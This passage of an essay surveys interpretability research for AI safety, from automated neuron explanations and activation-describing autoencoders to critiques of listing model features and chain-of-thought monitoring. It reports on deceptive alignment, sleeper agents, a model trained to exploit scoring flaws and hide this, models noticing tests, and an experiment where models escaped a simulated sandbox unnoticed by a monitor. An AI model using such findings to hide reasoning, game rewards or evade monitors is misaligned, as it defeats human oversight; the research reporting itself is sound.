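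The explanations describe correlations and not the mechanism behind them, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar text, where verification would most depend on it. OpenAI wanted eventually to use this approach to find safety problems in its largest models, but said the techniques were still a long way from revealing behaviour like dishonesty.

### A harder test of the best explanations

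Four months later, a group based mainly at Stanford tested the highest-scoring explanations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, roughly 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 of them at random.

Their first test checked whether each neuron activates on everything its explanation covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, and the team checked whether the neuron activated. The team also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. More than 95% of the test sentences were valid when checked by hand.

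The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that the explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Combining the two rates gives an average F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations did contain real information. But even the best 0.6% of them were wrong about as often as this, and a higher GPT-4 score within that group did not mean a more accurate explanation. (All the scores in the group were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a relationship to show.)

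Explanations with such errors could still score highly because OpenAI tested them on only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If "scones" turns up in one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so an explanation that wrongly includes scones will almost always go unpenalized. Leo Gao of OpenAI had already noticed that the explanations were too broad, according to the contributions listed by Bills and colleagues.

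Huang and colleagues set a strict standard by counting any activation above zero, however weak, whereas correlation mostly reflects strong activations. Some of the mistakes they counted may therefore matter little to the network. Their second test addresses this more directly by measuring whether the neurons affect what the model does.

GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has when the sentence says 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to the whole layer.

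On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as swapping neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception. The team found no task where swapping one neuron changed the answer, and agreed that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. But when they instead picked the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test sentences, the swaps had far more effect. So influential groups of neurons did exist, and the explanations failed to identify them.

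The explanations were also vaguely worded. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and an explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether mozzarella is included. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be better for writing explanations because its meaning is exact.

### Whether an AI explainer is safe to rely on

Chris Olah raised a different difficulty two weeks after OpenAI's publication. He thought automation had a significant chance of being very important, and that the best way for interpretability to keep up with AI's exponential growth might be to "hitch itself to the same exponential trend". But if AI audits other AI for safety, people need a reason to trust the auditor. Olah expected clever ways around this problem, though many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other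 safety methods, so it would add much less protection.

OpenAI's scoring offers some protection against a dishonest explainer, because the real activations come from the network and GPT-4 cannot alter them. If GPT-4 described a neuron involved in deception as responding to "legal vocabulary", its predictions would normally be poor and the score low. But the results of Huang and colleagues show that this protection is limited, because a description can be wrong about rare cases and still score almost perfectly. A dishonest explainer would have a strong incentive to be wrong about exactly those cases.

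Olah also compared automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Computers proved it, but people cannot follow the whole proof. The comparison favours automated interpretability too much, because a computer can check each step of a proof against fixed rules, and no such rules exist for an English sentence about a neuron. Olah preferred interpretability that people could do themselves, but proposed a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. That would preserve trust, but the speed of checking would again depend on how quickly people can work.

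Readers on LessWrong argued over whether the work was itself dangerous. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a discussion thread from May 2023, one commenter predicted that GPT-6 would be able to explain all its own neurons reasonably well, and thought this might let it improve itself. Another replied that studying data about a network doesn't make a harmless model dangerous, and that any model that is dangerous once it can do science was dangerous already. This reply is persuasive about GPT-4, whose explanations were mostly poor. It is weaker as a general rule, because a model that understands how networks work could help build a more capable one. Nate Soares had the same worry about interpretability research, regardless of who does it.

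Commenters in the thread also debated whether explaining a model always takes a larger one. If it does, nothing could explain the largest model, and the whole plan would fail. The main reply was that an explainer needs to be capable enough to understand one piece at a time, and a larger network has more pieces but not necessarily harder ones. For example, if every neuron in a network combined just two neurons from the layer below, a neuron in layer 32 would compute something very complicated in terms of the original text, but anyone who already understood layer 31 would have only one simple step left to learn. The opposing commenter doubted that this works for intelligence, because someone can understand every statement in an argument and still miss how they fit together.

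OpenAI's falling scores leave open whether the pessimist is right. The pessimist could point out that GPT-4 did worse as the explained models grew, even though it was far more capable than any version of GPT-2. But OpenAI's method related every neuron directly to the input text, which is what gets harder with depth in the imagined network. Nobody had yet tried to explain each layer in terms of the one below it at this scale.

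### Agents that run their own experiments

OpenAI's team had hoped that models would eventually form hypotheses, test them and try again. In 2024 a system called MAIA began to do this for image networks. In MAIA, a version of GPT-4 that can process images generates or edits pictures, observes how a neuron responds and plans the next experiment. To test MAIA, its developers built artificial neurons whose correct explanations they knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

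*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the one-step approach and extends it to the features found by sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart. On Google's Gemma-2 models, its explanations did better than one-step ones on a combination of several measures. Such an agent can catch the mistake about scones because it can write a sentence about scones instead of waiting for one to appear.

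An agent that investigates a whole model can also talk to it, and tools for looking inside the model don't always add much. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave such agents no clear gains.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic had better results with a related tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents two models trained together. The first receives all of a layer's activations at one point in a text and describes them in words. The second receives only those words and tries to reconstruct the activations. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 idea that a good explanation should let a reader recover the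 activations, but here the models are trained for the task, and the explanations cover a whole layer instead of one neuron.

The descriptions preserved 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The reward does not require them to be true, or even readable, so the team checked them in several other ways.

In one causal check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who had to grab a carrot. Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers then changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. Lines ending in "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

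Another check came from the training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions showed it representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The team guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples.

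The descriptions also contained many false statements. For instance, one description for a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check this against the text, but they have no such record of what a model believes, so nobody knows whether the same rules of thumb work for claims about a model's beliefs or plans.

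Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of one such belief, that the model is being tested. They counted a conversation as positive if any of 50 randomly chosen descriptions mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, fell when they pushed the other way, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found fewer cases of the belief than appeared in the model's own written reasoning.

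The most practical check was an audit in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why a model behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit 47 supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. With the descriptions, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. Searching the model's first-stage training data worked well on its own, and adding the descriptions to that search didn't help further. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

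These results partly answer Olah's concern about trust but also raise a new version of it, because the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model being examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy may report honestly even where the original would lie, since its training rewards a full account of the activations. They also acknowledge that it could add its own inferences, and that a model may be unable to put some dangerous information into words. The method is also too slow to cover everything a model does. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and describing every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens.

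### Reading the parameters directly

All these methods study activations, which vary with the input. A model that could read a network's parameters directly might avoid the problem of choosing test sentences. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do some of this. Given the 17,253 parameters of a small network as plain text, and no tools, it correctly identified the game the network had been trained to play, for all four games.

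The researchers released complete logs, and others quickly tested the results. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the four problems to a much smaller open model, which also solved them, taking 46 to 65 minutes each. The task was easier than it sounds because the network's inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) also turned the parameters into a picture with only three lines of code, and most of the games are easy to recognise in it.

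Astra also improved a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing 0.016% of its parameters, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs and reran the evaluation. The edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly but did not make it better at mathematics as such. Besides reading the weights, Astra wrote programs and ran the model on practice problems. According to Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, the experiments that relied only on reading involved networks of at most 172,000 parameters. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, then used a standard optimisation method to get the same effect in a few minutes, with an eighth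 as many changes.

Two further experiments are closer to what a safety check would need. In the first, Astra identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models, using a technique that human researchers had already published. Its answers matched direct measurements exactly. The second used a version of Google's Gemma 3 that was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When Astra could analyse the parameters with code but could not run the model, it failed in all four attempts. When it could also see the model's attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked out the sycophantic version in all three pairs, though Maier points out that this would happen by chance one time in eight. The Gemma 3 model has 270 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-2 XL.

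## The August 2023 case against listing a model's features

Better AI explainers would help researchers finish a list of a model's features sooner, but would not settle whether a finished list could show that the model is safe. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, posted on August 17, 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that it could not. The essay drew replies from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

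Segerie taught courses on AI safety and now regretted steering many students towards interpretability. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 student projects were about it. He went through 20 reasons for doing the research, listed by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and disagreed with most of them. He told readers that he would rather make claims that were too strong than hedge against every exception, so that people could dispute precise points.

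He called enumerative safety "doomed from the start". Some of his reasons concern the difficulty of listing a model's features, which faster or better methods might overcome, but others would still hold even if researchers had the complete list.

### Obstacles to making the list

Segerie argued that superposition makes the search for features intractable. If single neurons don't stand for single features, someone checking a model has to go through every set of neurons or, worse, every direction in the space of activations. The 6,400 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL form about 20 million pairs and more than 10^1,900 sets of all sizes.

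Although there are too many sets to check one by one, an algorithm can search for the directions that best account for a model's activations, just as a statistician can fit a line to data without trying every possible line. Elhage and colleagues had listed this approach a year earlier, and sparse autoencoders, which carry out such a search, later worked well enough to surprise Segerie. But no search of this kind guarantees that it has found everything, so researchers might produce a very long list and be unable to tell what is missing from it.

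Faster methods would help less with defining "feature", a term he considered intrinsically fuzzy. A claim about every feature requires a complete list, and two teams with different definitions could disagree about whether they had finished. A list can still be useful without an agreed definition. Birdwatchers' field guides are useful even though biologists still argue about what counts as a species.

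Segerie also pointed out that researchers had already tried something similar on vision models, using automatic methods to label neurons in projects such as CLIP-Dissect (2022). Most neurons had no simple explanation, and in his view the labels had not changed how anyone made vision systems safer. These results are discouraging, but they are weak evidence about whether a complete list of features would help. Superposition makes neurons the wrong units to label, and nobody was checking image classifiers for deliberate deception.

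Some researchers had gone beyond labelling features and changed the network itself. In 2018, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generated pictures of churches, often with trees. They marked the trees by hand, found the units most responsible for those parts of the pictures, and removed the trees by switching those units off. In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues similarly removed neurons responsible for biases. Segerie answered that more varied training images would probably have fixed the biases too. He also thought that neither method could work against deception, because both start from something visible in the network's behaviour, and a successfully deceptive model's outputs look fine.

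### What a complete list would leave open

Even if researchers had a complete list, with a correct explanation of every feature, they would still have to decide which features were dangerous. Segerie imagined finding a unit in an image network that seems to represent a gun. Researchers could not tell from the unit alone whether the network was dangerous or just good at recognising dangerous objects. He compared features to atoms, whose individual properties are a poor guide to whether the things they make up are dangerous.

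Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this objection by planning to check which circuits the deception features feed into. Segerie considered this the same plan restated "in terms of circuits rather than features".

Moving from features to circuits helps more with some dangers than with others. A circuit that finds security holes in software works the same way whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it, so even a complete understanding of the circuit would not show whether it is safe. The approach is more promising for lying, because a lying model represents one thing as true and asserts another, and researchers could look for that mismatch without classifying any feature as good or bad. But they would have to distinguish the features that represent the model's own beliefs from those that represent the beliefs of a character in a story. In 2022 Burns and colleagues had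 found directions in a model's activations that predict when it is saying something false, but according to Segerie the technique barely did better than the model's ordinary word predictions.

He also argued that a model's dangerous properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking, sycophancy and situational awareness, rather than low-level features. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It probably draws on many smaller features, including the date, the location and what the user currently needs. Each of these is harmless, and removing them would make the assistant less useful.

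Segerie asked how a map of the network showing that a model can write code and hack would differ from a regular evaluation. Ordinary tests can already reveal many such abilities. This is a good objection to using interpretability to find out what a model can do, but a weaker one to using it to find out what the model is inclined to do, because a deceptively aligned model would pass the evaluation.

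Harmless features might also become dangerous in combination. Five thousand features form about 12.5 million pairs and 21 billion groups of three. If any combination could be dangerous, the number of things to check grows exponentially again. Defenders of the plan can answer that most features never interact and that a map of the circuits would show which ones do. This is plausible for a narrow task like crossing out repeated names, but less so for planning, since a good planner can combine almost any relevant knowledge, including knowledge it has never combined before.

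### Plans that are not yet in the model

Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, raised a related problem in a March 2023 talk at MIT that he posted online in August. He expected advanced AI to learn as it goes and to do much of its thinking outside the network, in its environment. Predicting what such a system will do requires modeling that environment as well as understanding the network. Segerie borrowed Leahy's example of an AI that looks up instructions in a recipe book and follows them. Researchers could correctly label every feature of this AI and still not know what it would do until they had read the book.

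One reader objected that moving data in and out of the network would be too slow, so a powerful AI would do better to improve itself. Leahy strongly disagreed, but accepted that the question was a crux and that he could be wrong. Developments since then have mostly supported his view. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes systems that increasingly work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. In May 2026, AISI had assessed five sources of evidence for overseeing AI, including how a system stores its memories.

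Leahy's argument does not refute the kind of claim Olah hoped to make. A model that never lies on any input will not lie when the input is a page of the recipe book. But safe responses to individual inputs do not guarantee a safe result overall. An agent could carry out a hundred innocent-looking instructions while the plan connecting them exists only in its notes. Those notes are at least text, which people can read more easily than a network's activations.

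Leahy also objected on political grounds. He expected most mechanistic interpretability to make AI more capable without improving oversight, because institutions had no incentive to give up the added capability or submit to monitoring. He called the work of Olah's team brilliant but extremely early, and thought that for the moment it helped the image of companies like Anthropic more than it helped safety.

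A model may also lack a plan because it has had no reason to make one. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who argued that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so. It might only have concluded that obeying is a good strategy whenever an overseer is clearly present.

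Researchers who study activations on ordinary text would miss a plan like this, because nothing in that text would prompt it. A complete list of features might not reveal it either, since the model could form the plan later using ordinary knowledge and a general ability to plan. But the model in Hubinger's example must recognise when someone is overseeing it, and researchers can look for that. Anthropic later did so when it found a direction representing tests in a Claude model. Finding such a direction is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove deception, because an honest model may also notice that it is being tested.

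Hubinger had ranked possible interpretability tools on eight levels, of which only the top two offered a way to combat deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two and had already run into negative results at level four.

### Whether the objections reach all of interpretability

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that Segerie was judging new science the wrong way. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought that people in AI safety relied too much on reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and too little on pursuing whatever helped them understand the world better. He considered interpretability the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of deep learning, although he agreed that too many junior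 researchers were probably working on it.

Segerie and Ngo also disagreed about what to do instead. Segerie wanted AI that was safe by design, so that nobody would need to examine its internals. Ngo answered that designing AI for safety requires understanding those internals. Segerie pointed to the alternatives he had listed, but was told in the LessWrong discussion that he had asserted their value without arguing for it.

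*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses the more moderate sceptical view that researchers learn more efficiently by trying things out than by pausing to develop theories. It accepts that caution about investing too much in interpretability may be reasonable, but suggests that people who hold this view should hope someone else is investing heavily in it.

Ngo's examples are a good reason to do the research, but not to count on results by a particular date. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month cannot rely on a use that nobody has thought of yet. His reply also does not address the specific objections to enumerative safety.

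Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read the essay to see whether it would dissuade him. It mostly did not. He thought much of it amounted to a complaint that existing research was unimpressive, and that the answer was to do better research. Much of the rest was an argument against enumerative safety. Demski agreed with it, at least for the version Segerie had described, but he had a different use in mind.

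His plan was closest to "retargeting the search", finding the part of a model that represents its goal and replacing that goal with a better one. Segerie had himself called this promising because it might not require anyone to understand the whole model. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, suggested using the part of a model that predicts what humans would prefer. Several parts might match a small set of human answers equally well but behave differently in new situations. Interpretability could help choose between them, for example by showing which one relies on facts about human psychology.

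These replies considerably narrow what the essay establishes. Its strongest objections are to inferring that a model is harmless from a list of its harmless parts, and neither Demski nor Steiner needed that inference. But retargeting has its own difficulties, because someone has to show that the model has a goal stored in one place and that changing this goal changes everything the model does.

Two other replies also distinguished between uses of interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought mechanistic interpretability would have to achieve very ambitious goals but top-down methods would not. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind valued the research mainly for the new safety tools it might make possible. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later response, calls the essay largely well argued but disagrees with its conclusion.

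### Segerie's review of his own claims

Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed the essay and rated how likely each claim was to be correct. He was still happy to have written it but had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that control a model by adjusting its activations. The table gives his ratings for the claims about listing and explaining a model's parts.

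| Claim in the 2023 essay | Chance that it was correct | Segerie's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a model's features is not feasible | 30–70% | He may have been wrong, and a list could yet be the field's end goal |
| A list of features would not show which are dangerous | 70–90% | Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things |
| Interpretability cannot yet audit a model for deception | 30–70% | "Out of reach" was a little too strong, but other methods are much simpler |
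| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | The 2022 circuit for repeated names was still roughly the most interesting one in any language model |
| Automating interpretability may be harmful | 30–70% | Automatic discovery of features in Claude had not been very dangerous |
| Other methods probably do any given job better | 30–70% | Still basically right, with no counterexample that he could name outside toy tasks |

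Segerie had therefore changed his mind mostly about whether researchers could list a model's features, and much less about what the list would prove. But he also had new doubts about making the list, because some features might be spread over several layers or exist only while the model is computing something. He also expected some features to be beyond human understanding, because language models predict text better than people do.

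Segerie also used sleeper agents to make the worry about dormant plans concrete. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears in its input. If researchers listed its features using only texts without the trigger, Segerie expected them to find no feature for deception. He had not tested this and suggested that someone should. He also admitted that the comparison might be unfair, because a sleeper agent's training includes deceptive material.

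Anthropic had meanwhile detected sleeper agents by a different method, using simple probes, which are small classifiers that test a model's activations for one property. Segerie was very surprised by how well the probes worked in new situations, and he wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had deliberately trained to be harmful.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

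For systems of roughly human ability, Segerie preferred to read what the model writes while it reasons. A language model produces each token in a single pass through the network, and he did not believe a model could plan a takeover in one pass. It would have to write down at least part of its reasoning, where people or other programs could read it. He took the idea from an essay by Fabien Roger, who gave it a 20% chance of being right. Segerie gave it about 60%.

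He wanted developers to help make it true by training models to reason in small steps and preventing them from hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Another option, associated with Leahy, was to imitate a strong model with several weaker ones that send each other messages in plain English. Segerie liked the transparency of this approach but thought it would probably be very hard to engineer.

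Reading a model's written reasoning avoids some of the difficulties of enumerative safety. Nobody has to define a feature, and a plan made of harmless parts becomes visible once the model writes it down. But researchers already knew in 2023 that this reasoning may not match the process behind the model's answer. Training can also make the text less informative. Segerie cited Yudkowsky's warning that training a model to avoid thoughts a tool detects also teaches it to have thoughts the tool misses. Segerie used this against interpretability, but it applies equally to a program that reads the model's reasoning.

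For a while the evidence was encouraging. Researchers usually call a model's written reasoning its "chain of thought", and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, recommends investing in ways to monitor it but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that, in almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring, because a model that cannot control what it writes will find it harder to hide something.

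By the end of 2026 the outlook was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models could solve problems without written reasoning and control the reasoning they did write. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training could solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase their control over their written reasoning. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but the team concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid improving prediction, because it is one of their main goals.

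AISI found a similar trend when it tested models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports several of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

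This result matters for Segerie's premise because it shows how much more a model can now work out without leaving a record. A plan to seize power would still involve far more than forty minutes of school mathematics, so a model would probably have to write down parts of the plan. But the model could leave out more steps than any model could in 2023.

Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning, although they were less able to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told them to do this, so the test does not measure how often models hide things in ordinary use.

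In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and that the figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. The experiment suggests that watching a model's actions alone is becoming a poorer substitute for reading its reasoning.

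Segerie had recommended written reasoning partly so that safety would not depend on understanding a model's internals. If models write down less of their important reasoning, researchers will have to look inside them again. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well this works with models that reason in words and models that reason only in activations. They added hints, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion, to mathematics problems and other questions, and measured how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on the hint. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which hint to look for, whereas someone checking a model for deception may not know what plan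 to look for.

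## How complete an explanation would have to be

In a comment on Segerie's essay, Ryan Greenblatt described how much bottom-up research would have to explain before it could answer a question like "Is this model deceptively aligned?" Researchers would first need a way to divide a model into parts. They should then be able to pick almost any part at random and explain it very well on its own. Finally, they would combine these explanations into an account of the whole model that people could query.

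Greenblatt considered a part very well explained if the explanation accounted for 90% of the optimisation that training had applied to it. He added that the remaining 10% should not be predictably more important than the rest, so an explanation that covered the routine work but missed the clever work would fail. Picking parts at random prevents the cherry-picking Casper had complained about.

### Why 90% of the loss is too little

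Researchers usually score an explanation by how much of the loss it recovers, as Redwood did with induction heads. Greenblatt thought in terms of training compute instead, reasoning that people who understood 90% of the optimisation in a model should be able to build an AI as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute.

These measures diverge because a language model's first improvements take little compute. With a little training, it learns which words are common and how sentences usually end, and that removes most of the loss. Later abilities take far more compute and barely change the average loss. Suppose that a baseline that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7, that the full model has a loss of 2, and that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%.

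| Loss of the reconstructed model | Share of the loss explained | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 2.07 | 98.6% | 50% |
| 2.24 | 95% | 10% |
| 2.52 | 90% | 1% |

On these numbers, explaining 90% of the loss gives a model that performs like one trained with about 1% of the original's compute. Greenblatt estimated that his standard would require explaining "well above 99%" of the loss.

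*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue from December 2023, applied the same reasoning to GPT-4. Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris took the sceptical side against Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind. The sceptics roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5. It might therefore omit everything new in GPT-4, including whatever made it more dangerous.

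Nanda found this a good point but doubted that anyone needed 99%. He thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places where it was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, and that if so, researchers could study those places directly. The sceptics agreed that this would be a fair test. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation good enough to solve 40% would have to contain something that only GPT-4 had. They expected this to be about as hard as passing 98% on ordinary text, because writing a program uses so much of the model.

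### A 200,000-page explanation

Greenblatt also estimated how long a full explanation would be. Human concepts make it possible to describe a network more briefly than its parameters do, but he guessed that the saving would be at most a factor of 1,000. For a model with a trillion parameters, the calculation goes like this:

1. A trillion bits divided by 1,000 is a billion bits.
2. At 10 bits a word, that is 100 million words.
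3. At 500 words a page, that is 200,000 pages.

The first step assumes one bit per parameter, though Greenblatt did not state this assumption. Computers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits. Rounding it to 4 bits often does little harm, and some of what is left may be noise that needs no explanation. The right number of bits is therefore uncertain, and the explanation's length grows in proportion to it. The reading times below assume one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

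| Bits per parameter | Words | Pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 200,000 | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 400 million | 800,000 | 13 years |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 3.2 million | 53 years |

A hundred people could read even the longest version in about six months, although no single person would know all of it. Writing and checking it would take much longer. One researcher who wrote and tested a page a day would need 200,000 working days, or 800 years, to finish the shortest version and nearly 13,000 years to finish the longest.

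AI could write the explanation, as OpenAI had tried when it used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2 XL's neurons, but there would still be mistakes. If 1% of the pages were wrong, the shortest version would have 2,000 wrong pages, and nobody would know which ones. The OpenAI project also suggests that a 1,000-fold saving in length is optimistic. By Greenblatt's rule, at one bit per parameter, an explanation of GPT-2 XL could be as short as 150,000 words. But GPT-4's descriptions of the model's 307,200 neurons would come to about 3 million words at only ten words each, and most of them scored poorly.

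### How far off the field was

Greenblatt called the existing numbers "extremely bad". When researchers replaced parts of a model with their explanations of those parts, the modified model typically performed worse than a far smaller model, even though they had chosen the parts that were easiest to explain. One of the better cases, a study of curve detectors (neurons in an image network that respond to curved lines), explained about half of the loss. Greenblatt thought this was probably well under 10% of the optimisation. He would have considered the field much closer to success if anyone had got decent results on randomly chosen parts, however much labour it took.

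In the dialogue, the defence offered what it considered the best explanation of a component across all kinds of text. An attention head in GPT-2 small performs copy suppression, meaning it makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word when other parts of the model are about to repeat it. Letting the head do only this preserved 77% of its effect on the loss. A more specific account of how it does so preserved 30–40%. The sceptics replied that a safety case might need "many nines of reliability", as in 99.9%.

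The sceptics also questioned the standard examples. Researchers had labelled a neuron that activates on French text a French neuron, but the same model has several of these, and they presumably don't all do the same job. Each probably does something more specific that comes up only in French, and much of its value to the model may lie in how its activation differs from what "this text is French" would predict. Similarly, the sceptics guessed that a program that only continued repeated patterns might recover 10–20% of the loss due to an induction head, in line with Redwood's causal scrubbing results, and still be less than 1% of an explanation by Greenblatt's measure.

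Nanda's side suggested that the test itself might account for some of the missing performance. Components of a network adjust to one another, so replacing one with an average or with activations from another text can disturb the rest, even if the explanation is right. This problem is real, but it also means that researchers can't tell from a poor score whether the test disturbed the network or they missed a second algorithm, and a safety check has to distinguish the two.

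### Whether safety questions need this much

An incomplete explanation cannot rule out deceptive alignment, because the deception could be in the part that nobody has explained. Like Segerie, the sceptics thought that even a complete explanation might not be enough, because individually understood parts could still combine to produce scheming. They doubted that success would ever justify lowering the odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would lower a 10% estimate that a model was deceptive to about 1%, which would be valuable to a developer but fall far short of verification.

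Catching a deceptive model would require a much less complete explanation. If researchers found one suspicious mechanism and used it to construct an input on which the model tries to seize power, they would have strong evidence without understanding the rest of the model. The 90% standard therefore applies mainly to claims that something is absent, such as Olah's "a model will never lie". The two sides were fairly close on those claims, since Nanda's side was also pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it would need something like 99.9%.

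John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a middle way in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. He argued that if researchers can show that a small set of variables almost completely determines some behaviour, they can rule out the rest of the network as irrelevant to it, even before they understand how those variables work. Wentworth agreed that the precision would have to be high, and thought 99% was a reasonable rule of thumb. Rohin Shah answered that research on circuits was already trying to do this, but that nobody reached 99% with a circuit small enough to be meaningful, even for a single behaviour.

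### Nanda's change of mind

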